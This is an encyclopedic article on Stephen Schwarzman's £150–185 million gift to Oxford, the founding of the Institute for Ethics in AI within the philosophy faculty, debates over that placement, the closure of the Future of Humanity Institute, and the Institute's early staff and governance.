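# The Schwarzman gift and the founding of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

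## What Schwarzman gave and what the money was for

In June 2019 the University of Oxford announced a gift of £150 million from Stephen A. Schwarzman, the American financier who heads the investment firm Blackstone. The money was to pay for a new building, the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, and to start an Institute for Ethics in AI within the Faculty of Philosophy. The Institute launched in February 2021, and the Centre opened to academics in October 2025. By then Schwarzman had increased his gift to £185 million. Some academics, students and local groups objected to the gift, mainly because of how Blackstone makes its money.

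### The donor and the University

Schwarzman took degrees at Yale and Harvard Business School, and in 1985 he and Peter Peterson founded Blackstone. The firm became known for private equity, which means buying companies with investors' money and often heavy borrowing, running them for some years and then selling them at a profit. The borrowing makes the returns so large. Suppose a firm buys a company for £100 million, with £30 million from investors and £70 million from lenders, and later sells it for £130 million. Once the lenders have their £70 million back, £60 million remains, so a 30% rise in the price has doubled the investors' money (leaving interest aside). Borrowing magnifies losses in the same way, and the purchased company has to carry the debt. *Too Close for Comfort* (Jacob, 2019), an article in the Oxford student magazine *Isis*, puts the usual holding period at five to seven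 years, during which the new owner cuts costs and increases cash flow.

Blackstone later moved into hedge funds, property and credit, and by 2024 property was its biggest business, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The firm managed a little over $500 billion when Oxford announced the gift. Lake (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it was managing more than $1.3 trillion.

By 2019 Schwarzman had given $100 million to the New York Public Library (in 2007) and $150 million to Yale (in 2015). He had also announced $350 million for a new college of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October 2018. He had also chaired a forum of business leaders that advised President Trump.

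Oxford's faculties are what most universities would call departments. Those for subjects such as history, languages and philosophy belong to the Humanities Division, which teaches about a quarter of Oxford's students. In 2019 the humanities faculties were spread across the city, and the University had wanted for years to bring them together. Louise Richardson, then Vice-Chancellor (Oxford's title for its chief executive), went looking for the money.

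### How the gift came about

In 2003, Oxford bought the former hospital site that is now the Radcliffe Observatory Quarter. In her annual address to the University, *Vice-Chancellor's Oration 2019*, Richardson (2019) traced the ambition for a humanities centre to that purchase. A University spokesperson likewise told Jacob that Oxford had been discussing such a building for over a decade before Schwarzman became involved.

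In December 2017 Richardson went to New York to see Schwarzman, who had no previous involvement with Oxford. She brought a plan to house the humanities faculties together, with some space for plays and festivals. In Forbes' *Why Blackstone Cofounder Steve Schwarzman Donated $188 Million To Support The Humanities*, an interview from the time of the announcement, Schwarzman recalled thinking that the plan "didn't seem ambitious enough" and that the venues were too small. Richardson replied that Oxford had dreamt of something bigger but had scaled it back because of worries about fundraising. He asked her to work out what would be perfect for the University. Silicon Republic, a technology news site, also reported that the gift went beyond her modest first plan.

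The Institute seems to have been Schwarzman's own idea. He told Forbes that he proposed it during the talks, and Forbes added that Oxford hesitated before agreeing. His later account, in the Schwarzman Centre's *In conversation with Stephen Schwarzman*, is less definite about whose idea it was. In that version, Richardson approached him about uniting the humanities, and then "we discussed" an AI ethics institute and much larger performance spaces. Richardson also brought in Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, after a potential donor who had read Shadbolt's book on living with smart machines asked to meet him. According to the Wall Street Journal, Shadbolt helped design the Institute's concept. Oxford had gone to New York to ask for a building, and it got a bigger one along with an institute it had not asked for but soon had its own reasons to want.

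Accounts differ on how long the talks lasted. Richardson's visit took place 18 months before the announcement. Schwarzman gave the same starting point in Fox Business' *Blackstone CEO*, saying that the head of Oxford brought him the project in late 2017. Jacob wrote that the two sides negotiated over three years, which would put the start in 2016, but he gave no source for the figure and belonged to a group that had signed an open letter against the gift. The shorter span has better support, since the donor and the Vice-Chancellor each dated the first approach to the same few weeks. Contact between their staffs before the meeting might explain the gap, but none of these accounts mentions any. Jacob also reported that a non-disclosure agreement covers the negotiations, so the papers are unavailable.

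### What Oxford announced

*University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, published by the University of Oxford on 19 June 2019, gives the terms that Oxford made public. Seven faculties would move into one building: philosophy, history, English, music, theology, linguistics, and medieval and modern languages. Some humanities subjects, such as classics, were not included. The building would also have a new library, a 500-seat concert hall, a 250-seat auditorium, exhibition and performance spaces, and studios for broadcasting and sound. The Institute for Ethics in AI would also be based there, as part of the Faculty of Philosophy.

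Oxford called the £150 million a "foundational gift", and in the same announcement it opened a campaign to raise more money for the building and its programmes. It also said the investment would allow it to increase its academic posts and scholarships. Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) said outright that the gift would create new posts and scholarships. This was probably an overstatement, at least for the gift as a whole, because in her address that October Richardson listed fundraising for academic posts and student scholarships among the work still to be done before the building opened.

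A bigger misunderstanding was that the £150 million was for AI ethics. The Associated Press report, *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies* (Kirka, 2019), opened by saying that Schwarzman had given the money for a new institute on the ethics of AI. It mentioned the humanities building in the second paragraph, as something the donation would "also" fund. The first sentence of the BBC's *Oxford University accepts £150m from US private equity boss* made the same mistake, and Silicon Republic wrote that Schwarzman had given the money to investigate the ethics of AI.

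Under Oxford's terms, the £150 million creates the Schwarzman Centre, and the Institute is one part of it. But Schwarzman talked about AI in one interview after another, and he told the BBC that he was giving the money because AI was the major issue of our age. Reporters who took the gift's purpose from him rather than from Oxford's terms would have put the Institute first. The Independent's *Trump-supporting billionaire gives Oxford University £150m to help stop AI destroying humanity* correctly reported in its opening sentence, though not in its headline, that only part of the donation would fund the Institute.

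### The sums, and the Institute's share

Schwarzman added to the gift twice. In March 2022 the University of Oxford announced that the city council had approved the building and that he was giving another £25 million, which brought the total to £175 million. On 23 February 2023, at the ceremony to start construction, it announced £10 million more, for a total of £185 million. Both additions went to the building project, so they do not seem to have added to whatever share of the original £150 million was meant for AI ethics.

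The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the Oxford grant had "ultimately totaled over £190 million", but did not explain the figure. Oxford still put the gift at £185 million when the building opened twenty months later. Oxford's figure is safer because it comes from the recipient.

No figure has turned up for the Institute's share of the £150 million gift. Oxford gave no breakdown in its 2019 announcement or in its public updates on the building in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and Schwarzman gave no figure in his interviews with Forbes, the BBC or the Schwarzman Centre. When Oxford introduced the Institute's first academics, in *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*, it described the Institute as announced "as part of a £150m gift". John Tasioulas, the Institute's first director, told the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the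 APA in 2022 that the Institute had its origins in the donation, but neither he nor Oxford specified the share. It can't be worked out by subtracting the cost of the building either, because Oxford had not disclosed the full cost when the building opened.

The Institute's size allows a rough guess at its share of the gift. In March 2022 it had a core team of eight academics and four doctoral students. At a generous £150,000 a year each, they would cost £18 million over ten years, or 12% of the original £150 million. Funding the same team permanently from an endowment that yields 4% a year would take £45 million, or 30%. The real share could fall outside that range, because the Institute planned to grow and Oxford has not said in these announcements whether the money is an endowment or a sum to spend. But the Institute would have to be very different to use up most of the gift, and Oxford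 also had to pay for the largest building project in its history out of the same money.

### The largest gift since the Renaissance

Oxford announced the £150 million as the largest single donation to the University "since the Renaissance". According to Silicon Republic, the University hesitated to call the gift its largest ever because donors centuries ago often gave land, which is hard to value in modern money. Historians were confident, however, that it was the largest since the Renaissance. Oxford did not name an older gift that might have been bigger, so outsiders have little to check.

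The wording has changed since, starting on the day of the announcement, when Richardson told the BBC's *Today* programme that this was "the biggest gift in modern times". At the start of construction in 2023, Oxford called the £185 million "the biggest gift in the University's history", with no mention of the Renaissance, and the Institute for Ethics in AI used similar words when it moved into the building. For the opening in 2025, the University went back to "modern times". The 2023 claim is the strongest but least supported, because nobody had worked out in the meantime how to value old land. Oxford was also counting three gifts, made over nearly four years, as one.

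The claim holds easily against other modern gifts to Oxford, even counting only the first £150 million. The university's second-largest gift, by its own ranking, is the £100 million that the chemicals company INEOS gave in 2021 for research on antimicrobial resistance. The venture capitalist Michael Moritz and his wife gave £75 million for scholarships in 2012.

The BBC's further claim that Schwarzman's donation was the largest ever to a UK university is less certain. The BBC compared it with the £100 million that the hedge-fund manager David Harding had given Cambridge a few months before. But AFP, the French news agency, noted in a survey of such gifts that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation gave Cambridge $210 million for scholarships in 2000. That was about £140 million at the time, less than Schwarzman gave, but adjusted for inflation it was worth more than £150 million by 2019. The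 BBC's claim is true only if one ignores inflation or excludes gifts from foundations.

On 31 March 2026, the University of Cambridge announced a larger commitment of £190 million from Chris Rokos, a British hedge-fund manager, which it believed to be the biggest individual donation to a British university in modern times (*Cambridge to establish Rokos School of Government*, 2026). The total exceeds Schwarzman's by £5 million, but it depends on money still to come. Rokos agreed to give £130 million at first and then up to £60 million more, which Cambridge has to match. His initial gift is smaller than Schwarzman's initial gift, and his total will be larger only if nearly all of the second part arrives. Schwarzman's gift remains the largest that Oxford has received in modern times, but Oxford can no longer safely call it the British record.

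### From the first timetable to the opening

Oxford first planned to have the building ready by autumn 2024, a timetable it called ambitious on its estates pages. Richardson gave the same year in her October 2019 address. (Jacob's article gives 2022 near the beginning, but a later passage implies 2024, so 2022 looks like an error.) By 8 March 2022, when the city council's planning committee unanimously approved the design, the target had moved to 2025. Three months later, the University's *Marking three years since the announcement of the new Humanities building* reported that preparatory work had begun on the site and that the Institute was in temporary rooms in the Biochemistry Building. Full construction started in February 2023.

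The schedule held from then on. The University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* gave 13 October 2025 as the date the building would open to academics, and it opened that day, about a year later than first planned. The finished building, by Hopkins Architects, has about 25,300 square metres of space, compared with the 23,000 that Richardson described in 2019. It houses all seven faculties, the library and the Institute. It also houses the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the social effects of digital technology and was not mentioned in the 2019 announcement.

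Schwarzman had found the arts spaces too small in the first plan. They were built at the size Oxford promised in 2019, with a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat theatre. There are also a black-box theatre, a dance studio, a cinema, an exhibition space and a museum for the University's Bate Collection of historic musical instruments. The public waited another six months for its own programme, which began with a free open weekend on 25 and 26 April 2026.

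## Why Oxford placed AI ethics in its philosophy faculty

Oxford placed its institute for AI ethics in the Faculty of Philosophy, though computer science, law or the school of government could also have claimed it. The donor, the computer scientist who led the proposal and the first director all defended the choice, but for different reasons.

### Schwarzman's worry about AI

Schwarzman's interest in AI began on a bus in Beijing in 2015, when he happened to sit next to Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. The two spent 90 minutes in traffic, according to Forbes, and Ma told him that the effects of AI would be astonishing but might include huge unemployment. Schwarzman returned to China often in 2017 and 2018 to raise money for a scholarship programme and met founders of AI companies there. The Wall Street Journal reported that he learned of a used-car business that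 evaluated its cars with AI.

Schwarzman concluded that the United States was falling behind, and he made his gift to MIT in response. He also concluded that somebody had to control how the technology entered society, and he wanted Oxford for this. He told the student newspaper Cherwell that Oxford's work in the humanities and philosophy would "complement what the 'hard' scientists were doing around the world".

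Schwarzman expected governments to act too late. He told Forbes that they mostly write rules after something has gone wrong, and that the rules should come first this time because this crisis was "guaranteed". Governments had already struggled to contain the internet's harms, and he told Kirka that no one wanted to repeat that. In his Fox Business interview he proposed that governments, companies and university ethicists jointly "referee" which uses of AI to introduce, and when. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which states do not let spread just because somebody wants it.

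Schwarzman thought that the people regulating AI would need to know what they were protecting, and that philosophers could help them. He had been to a conference where a computer was making paintings, and he thought AI would challenge people's sense of what is important about being human. He told Forbes that anyone who could work out what that is would know how to regulate AI.

Philosophy could address only part of Schwarzman's main fear, which was that AI would take people's jobs, cutting tax revenue, raising social costs and changing how people vote. To decide how fast to let employers automate, or who should support the people they lay off, a government would need economics as well as an account of what matters in human life. Philosophers had also done little work on their own part of the problem. John Tasioulas, the Institute's first director, admitted in the Blog of the APA's *Interview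 with John Tasioulas* that they had neglected the nature and value of work.

### Shadbolt's proposal

In late 2018 Oxford approached Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who had worked on AI since the late 1970s. From January 2019 he and a steering committee shaped the proposal for the Institute. He described two of the committee's eight members as philosophers. The others included a second computer scientist, an engineer, a medical ethicist and a member of the Oxford Internet Institute, so the proposal did not come from philosophers alone.

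Shadbolt explained the thinking in a talk on 9 November 2019, which the University of Oxford recorded. He argued that ethical questions arise almost everywhere people use AI, even where it does obvious good. For example, the AI company DeepMind had built a system that detects eye disease in retinal scans, and people asked whether the patients had properly consented to the use of their data. Many of the questions are old. In the 1980s, researchers building "expert systems" to imitate specialists already had to ask whether anyone could trust a machine's diagnosis and what would happen to the experts it displaced. If the same questions come back with each generation of the technology, it makes some sense to give them to people who study the questions rather than the latest method.

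Shadbolt's more explicit reason was the poor quality of what others were producing. A recent count had put the number of AI ethics codes in the low hundreds. Many resembled one another, and he suspected that a lot of it was virtue signalling. He said Oxford's effort would be different because it would be part of a philosophy faculty's research, in a tradition where "the philosophical questions are primary". Oxford could build on the work of famous moral philosophers such as Derek Parfit, Iris Murdoch and Mary Warnock, and had about a dozen centres and departments doing related work. He also told the audience that the Institute was "a very minority part" of the £150 million, and that its money was for people.

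In a statement that Jessop reported for Reuters, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, agreed that Oxford's history in philosophy made it "ideally placed". He had founded the Open Data Institute with Shadbolt, so he was not a neutral judge.

### Tasioulas on law, rights and democracy

Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, was blunter. In an interview with Pickles (2020), *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*, he complained that too much AI ethics was "a rehash of the language of corporate governance", or just soundbites and buzzwords. For instance, a company can promise oversight and accountability, and settle who approves a decision, without asking whether the decision is fair.

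Tasioulas also objected to using the law as the framework for judging AI. Ethics goes deeper, he argued, because people can always ask whether an existing law is acceptable, and because they need more than legal rules to live well. Suppose the law lets an employer reject job applicants by software alone. People could still ask whether the applicants deserved to have a person read what they wrote. Philosophers had worked on past government reports about censorship, IVF and gambling, he said, but none had been involved in the recent House of Lords report on AI.

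Kate Crawford, a founder of the AI Now Institute, thought the field needed "less on ethics and more on power". Tasioulas (2022) replied that remarks like this rest on too narrow an idea of ethics. A person deciding whether to use a robot as a carer and a parliament deciding how companies may build one both have to judge which values matter most. This is hard to deny, but Crawford's worry remains, because a sound judgement about values changes little if the companies building the robots can ignore it.

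Tasioulas wanted to replace the corporate language with an approach founded on human rights and democracy. The University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI* page describes human rights as "core ethical norms that protect human dignity". It describes democracy as the form of government that best expresses human rights and puts them into effect, and that also secures other goods, such as peace.

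Suppose a government automates its welfare payments. Most claimants are happier because the money comes faster, but a few lose their payments without explanation or appeal. Someone who only adds up satisfied preferences might approve. Someone who starts from human rights would ask what the government owes each claimant, including those few, and someone who starts from democracy would ask who chose the system and whether citizens can change it. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' abstract of his 2022 essay, Tasioulas criticised the preference-counting approach, which he considered dominant in AI. He proposed an alternative in which many values count, procedures matter as well as outcomes, and people's participation is central.

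The two foundations can conflict. Voters may like a facial recognition system that violates a minority's rights. The Institute's position requires only that democracies protect rights better than other governments do. That is plausible, but it does not resolve such cases. Tasioulas did not think philosophers should settle them. He told Pickles that AI policy should be decided democratically, and that experts in ethics can improve the debate.

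### The argument from medical ethics

Oxford's official case leaned on a precedent. According to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI* page, philosophers did much to develop medical ethics some forty years earlier, and AI now needs "a similar ethical intervention". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Philosophers helped to shape medical ethics, and the result was good.
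2. AI now raises ethical questions of similar weight.
3. What worked for medicine will probably work for AI.
4. So philosophers should lead the work on AI, and a philosophy faculty is the right home for it.

The University asserted the first two steps more or less outright. The choice of home depends on the other two.

Shadbolt's example was Mary Warnock. After the first IVF birth, in 1978, doctors and scientists could create human embryos outside the body, but Britain had no law on how those embryos could be used. In 1982 the government asked Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry, with members from medicine, law and other fields. Its 1984 report recommended a 14-day limit on keeping embryos for research and a statutory body to license the work. Parliament put both into law in 1990. Shadbolt credited Warnock with leading the thinking behind the regulatory framework, and he thought a conversation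 among many parties, grounded in serious ethics, had let Britain find a way forward. He expected problems such as informed consent and fair access to have close equivalents in AI.

The Warnock Committee is good evidence that a philosopher can help a country through a dispute of this kind, but weaker evidence for putting the work in a philosophy faculty. Warnock led a mixed group, and her authority came from the government that appointed her. Her task was also narrower. A limited number of clinics and laboratories handled embryos, so a regulator could inspect them and refuse a licence, but nobody could list all the places where people use AI.

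Tasioulas drew a different lesson from medicine, which he called both a good example and "a cautionary tale". In the Blog of the APA interview, he said that medical ethics becomes thin and bureaucratic when it loses touch with philosophy, crediting the point to his Oxford colleague Julian Savulescu. He added that its best contributors, such as Warnock and Onora O'Neill, had worked on medicine as part of much broader philosophical work. This is a better argument for placing the institute in the philosophy faculty than the University's own, because it explains why people working on AI ethics should stay among philosophers.

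### Mittelstadt's objection

Mittelstadt (2019), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, challenged the comparison with medicine in the same year as the gift. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, he noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and that many had converged on principles close to the four used in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. He doubted that they would work as well in AI, because AI development lacks several things that medicine has.

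Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a duty to act in the patient's interest. AI companies owe their main duty to their shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, and its standards were revised after terrible failures, as when the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. Computing associations have written codes too, but these are short and theoretical.

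Medicine also has ethics committees and professional boards that turn principles like autonomy into rules for actual cases. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a board can take away the doctor's licence. A software engineer expelled from a professional association can generally keep working, because the job needs no licence. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cited a meta-analysis which found that codes reduce unethical behaviour only where organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

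Mittelstadt was criticising lists of principles, not philosophy itself. But if he is right, the third step of Oxford's argument fails as it stands, because philosophers in medicine could work through a profession, regulators and courts. He recommended, among other things, licensing the developers of high-risk systems, studying real products inside companies, and judging whole businesses rather than individual engineers.

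Neither Shadbolt nor Tasioulas named Mittelstadt in the talk and interviews where they made their case, but some of what they said serves as a reply. Shadbolt shared the low opinion of ethics codes and offered the Institute as something better. (One member of his committee, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, had been more hopeful about codes. The Future of Life Institute's *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* page lists a recommended grant of $125,000 for him to start developing one, with medicine as the model.)

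Tasioulas acknowledged to the Blog of the APA that AI affects law, war, the arts and much else, and that nobody can credibly be an ethical expert on all of it. He proposed combining philosophical training with real knowledge of a particular domain. This helps with AI in a hospital, where medicine's duties and regulators already apply, more than with a general-purpose system that a company sells to everyone.

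His answer to Crawford also partly answers Mittelstadt. A licensing board has to make value judgements to decide what to punish. Mittelstadt wrote that words like "fairness" and "dignity" hide deep disagreements, and that "the real work" starts with resolving them. Moral philosophers are well suited to that work, but the Institute's own wording has the same problem, since it defines human rights by their protection of human dignity.

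The founders could also have replied that AI's lack of such rules could be a reason to start work on them, though this reply does not appear in those interviews or the talk. By Mittelstadt's own account, medicine acquired many of its modern safeguards after scandals, and people had to work out what the new rules should be. But the reformers of medicine started with an established profession, and AI has none. Mittelstadt's objection does not rule out that philosophers are necessary, but it seriously weakens the idea that they could repeat their success in medicine without new laws and regulators.

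### What the faculty offers

Tasioulas told Pickles that Oxford's faculty suited the task because it was the largest philosophy department in the English-speaking world and its undergraduates have always studied philosophy alongside another subject. Shadbolt said that Oxford introduced philosophy, politics and economics when students had come to need economics, and later added joint philosophy degrees with physics, mathematics and computer science. He hoped that the Institute would produce ethics modules, which his own department badly needed.

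Oxford's joint degree in computer science and philosophy is more relevant than the size of its philosophy faculty, since a large faculty can still ignore AI, while the degree trains people who can follow both the technical and philosophical sides of an argument about it. The Institute's main academics also hold established posts rather than jobs that depend on short-term grants. Tasioulas said that this freed them to choose their own questions and made them genuine peers of other Oxford philosophers.

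The obvious drawback is distance from the people who build AI. The first academic team consisted entirely of philosophers, according to the university's announcement. Tasioulas saw the danger of speculating about machines that nobody could build, and relied on close ties with Oxford's computer scientists to prevent it. Those ties seem to have been friendly from the start. In December 2019 an Oxford computer science group said it looked forward to helping shape the Institute's research agenda.

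But placing the institute in computer science would have solved only part of the problem. Tasioulas acknowledged that private companies do much of the most innovative work on AI, and Mittelstadt wanted researchers to study systems in commercial settings that were closed to outsiders. A computer scientist at Oxford may understand such a system better than a philosopher does, but still needs the company's permission to examine it.

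### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosophy faculty already housed a research group with a strong interest in AI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risk of extinction, and it became an early centre for research on AI safety. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, and closed on 16 April 2024.

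In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, who had worked at FHI for many years, gave a fuller account in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), describing a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after both the funder and the University had approved it. In 2018 FHI received £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but much of it went unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to hire and later stopped hiring. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the University in 2021 to escape the restrictions.

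Sandberg warned that his history would not be unbiased or complete. He also blamed FHI, which he said had put too little effort into its relations with the faculty, made "serious missteps" in dealing with other parts of the University, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

The University has said little in reply. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, but gave no reasons. Cherwell also mentioned the scandal over a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996. The email became public about 15 months before the closure, so it cannot explain the 2020 freeze, but it may have influenced the decision not to renew contracts.

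It is hard to say how much of the failure was the faculty's fault, because only one side has given details. In 2020, while FHI could not hire, the faculty was helping to build up the new Institute, and one of the Institute's first research fellows came from FHI. No one has shown that the two decisions were connected, but the faculty was clearly able to support a new group that it wanted. The Institute is also harder to close than FHI was, because its professors have established posts. FHI deliberately used contracts of two or three years, which the faculty could let run out.

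The slow administration is a more serious worry, because AI changes quickly and the Institute depends on the same faculty. The academic standards that Tasioulas counted as a strength are another. Sandberg recalled that, in the early years, some candidates for research jobs had to satisfy faculty members from outside FHI. A faculty that judges people by their philosophy may find it hard to hire an engineer the Institute needs.

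### Harcourt's version

Edward Harcourt, the director in 2026 (still interim in March), has kept the comparison with medicine. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *About the Institute* page still describes the aim as doing for AI what philosophers did for medical ethics "40 years ago". The Institute now describes its research as spanning philosophy, law, social science and computer science, "anchored in philosophy and humane learning", and it produces apps and open-source code. This partly answers the complaint about distance from engineers. Harcourt calls the present "our 'ethics moment'", because AI has turned the world's attention to questions about the human good and the human mind that philosophers have studied for centuries.

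Harcourt made a different argument for philosophy in *Beyond Regulation*, where he wrote that AI ethics should do more than help to regulate machines. Long before AI, people had imagined workers as parts of a production line and thinking as a kind of computation. AI puts this picture of humanity into practice. Harcourt thinks the picture is false, and that part of the job of AI ethics is to argue against it and offer a better one. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) added that criticism of AI can become a way for people to hide their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

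If AI ethics includes the question of whether the mind is a machine, it belongs naturally in a philosophy faculty, whether or not the comparison with medicine holds. Harcourt's view is also close to Schwarzman's 2019 remark about first working out what is important in being human, but it fits less easily with Tasioulas's foundations. Harcourt argued that new technologies change what people value, as the railways did when they made speed a goal in itself, and he expects people who live with AI to value privacy differently. If he is right, the Institute cannot treat a right to privacy as a fixed standard for judging AI, because AI will have helped to change what people want that right to protect.

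## Setting up and launching the Institute, 2019 to 2021

Oxford announced the Institute in June 2019, when it had not yet hired anyone to work there. It started a series of seminars and recruited a small team before the official launch 20 months later.

### The first seminars

The first seminar took place on 11 November 2019 in the lecture theatre of the Weston Library. Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher who had hosted a University podcast series on AI, chaired it, and Shadbolt spoke first, on the Institute's aims. Only members of the University could attend. According to the University's notice, *Launch of the Ethics in AI seminar series*, an early aim was to show people at Oxford what research colleagues in other departments were already doing.

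The University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Seminar* lists eight speakers. Four came from the Oxford Internet Institute and only two, Carissa Véliz and Tom Douglas, from the philosophy faculty. Mittelstadt, who doubted that AI could copy medical ethics, spoke about reuniting ethics and law.

Oxford postponed the second seminar from 2 December to 27 January 2020, according to the podcast listing in Metacast's *Ethics in AI*. Allan Dafoe and Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute talked about governing AI, and other speakers covered employment and the news. Before the end of the year, Véliz and Prunkl had jobs at the new Institute.

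### Hiring the first team

Oxford advertised for a director on 3 December 2019 and gave candidates six weeks to apply. The University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Institute Director* advertisement accepted a doctorate in any relevant field, but the director had to work with other disciplines "from the Institute's footing in Philosophy". The director also had to be willing to help with fundraising, so Oxford evidently did not expect Schwarzman's money to cover everything it planned.

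The University began looking for other staff before it had a director. In January 2020 it advertised two permanent associate professorships. It then invited applications for up to two research fellowships, each lasting three years, with a deadline of 1 April. It told applicants that they did not need to have worked on AI ethics before.

In September 2020 Oxford named the Institute's first team of seven. John Tasioulas was to start as director in October. He came from King's College London, where he ran a centre for politics, philosophy and law, and had previously taught at Oxford for 12 years. The two associate professors were Véliz, who was already at Oxford, and Milo Phillips-Brown, who came from MIT. The postdoctoral fellows were Prunkl and Ted Lechterman, who came from the Hertie School in Berlin. The other two members were doctoral students.

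Karen O'Brien, the head of Oxford's humanities, said in the University of Oxford announcement that the Institute had become a leading research centre "almost overnight", although its director had not yet started. The announcement also presented Véliz's book *Privacy Is Power*, due out later that month, as one of the Institute's first pieces of work, but she must have written most of it in her previous job.

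### What the college posts involve

The associate professors also worked for Oxford's colleges, which are self-governing and teach undergraduates in tutorials, usually with one to three students at a time. Véliz became a tutorial fellow at Hertford College, and Phillips-Brown became one at Jesus College, which Shadbolt heads.

The University of Oxford's advertisement for the Hertford post, *Associate Professorship (or Professorship) in Philosophy*, required research in ethics, including AI ethics, and tutorials on "a range of subjects within Philosophy". It also listed graduate supervision, administration and pastoral care. The university's advertisement for the Jesus post, *Associate Professorship (or Professorship) of Philosophy*, also included teaching ethics to computer science students, something Shadbolt had hoped for.

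The tutorials take up a fair amount of time. When Hertford sought cover for a permanent philosopher from 2024, the University of Oxford's *Departmental Lecturer in Ethics* advertisement set the load at six "weighted hours" a week in term. Oxford counts an hour with one student as one weighted hour, with two as 1.25, and with three as 1.5. A lecturer teaching students in pairs would therefore spend just under five hours a week in tutorials, or about 115 hours a year over three eight-week terms, before any preparation, lectures or supervision.

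So the posts also supply ordinary philosophy teaching that Oxford would need even without AI, which leaves less time for research. In return, the tutors get a permanent job, subject to a review in the first few years, and a place on the college's governing body. They also have to keep up with the rest of philosophy, as Tasioulas thought people in applied ethics should.

Postdoctoral fellows could also have college duties. The University of Oxford's *Early Career Research Fellow in Ethics in AI (Moral/Political Philosophy)* (2021) describes a three-year fellowship at Corpus Christi College that came with three hours of paid ethics teaching a week and a role in undergraduate admissions.

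### The online launch

The Institute launched on 16 February 2021 with an online panel about AI and democracy. Richardson introduced the event, Tasioulas chaired it, and more than 1,300 people watched, according to the University of Oxford. The speakers were:

- Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher at Apple University, the technology company's internal school, who also had a post at Berkeley.
- Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale who specialises in democratic theory.
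- Nigel Shadbolt, as chair of the Institute's Steering Group.

The University of Oxford's *AI and Democracy Event Launches Institute for Ethics in AI* (2021) set out the panel's questions, including how AI could improve public decisions without "usurping our rational autonomy" and whether it could allow more radical forms of political participation. Tasioulas held that reaching decisions by reasoning, alone or as a society, is part of human dignity, so citizens could lose something important by handing those decisions to an AI system, even if it chose better policies than a parliament does.

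Another question was how to use AI for public goods, such as protection from Covid-19, while respecting individual rights. Michael Parker, a member of the Steering Group, had already advised the National Health Service on the ethics of its contact-tracing app.

The panel also had to consider whether AI and the power of big technology companies threatened the public reasoning that democracy depends on. Cohen worked for Apple, one of the largest of those companies. Véliz had said a few months earlier that the Institute's research would be "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech". Inviting Cohen did not contradict that, but it showed that the Institute was willing to include people from the industry in its discussions.

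On the day of the launch, Oxford also announced that Vincent Conitzer would join as Head of Technical AI Engagement and professor of computer science and philosophy. He was a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke University, and had recently worked on how people should decide together what goals AI systems pursue. He hoped to help the Institute "engage directly with technical research and development".

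Oxford had also argued for some distance from that work. In a job description from the same spring, *Associate Professorship or Professorship in Political Philosophy (Ethics in AI)* (2021), the university wrote that "locating fundamental inquiry away from technological application" would give researchers room to define the core principles, and that they would then test their ideas through contact with the people who make and use AI. Conitzer's appointment gave a team of philosophers someone who could provide that contact.

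### Who governs and who advises

The Faculty of Philosophy governs the Institute. The director reports to the chair of the faculty's board, and the faculty recruits the academics, sometimes together with another department. The faculty therefore has real power over the Institute. It used such power to freeze hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Shadbolt chaired the Steering Group. Oxford's announcements from 2020 and 2021 do not explain what this group could decide.

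The Advisory Council came later. It first met on 28 October 2021, eight months after the launch, and was to meet twice a year. The Institute for Ethics in AI named eight members:

| Member | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Michael Ignatieff (chair) | President and Rector of the Central European University |
| Claire Craig | Provost of The Queen's College, Oxford |
| Charles Godfray | Director of the Oxford Martin School |
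| Beeban Kidron | Film-maker and campaigner for children's rights online |
| Onora O'Neill | Philosopher, former President of the British Academy |
| Anand Rao | Head of AI at the consultancy PwC |
| Fernanda Viégas | Principal Scientist at Google |
| Yi Zeng | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences |

The Council's job is to "advise, guide and inform" the Institute and to bring in outside views. That description gives it no power to hire anyone or overrule the director. It also met too late to advise on the first appointments, since Tasioulas had already been in post for a year.

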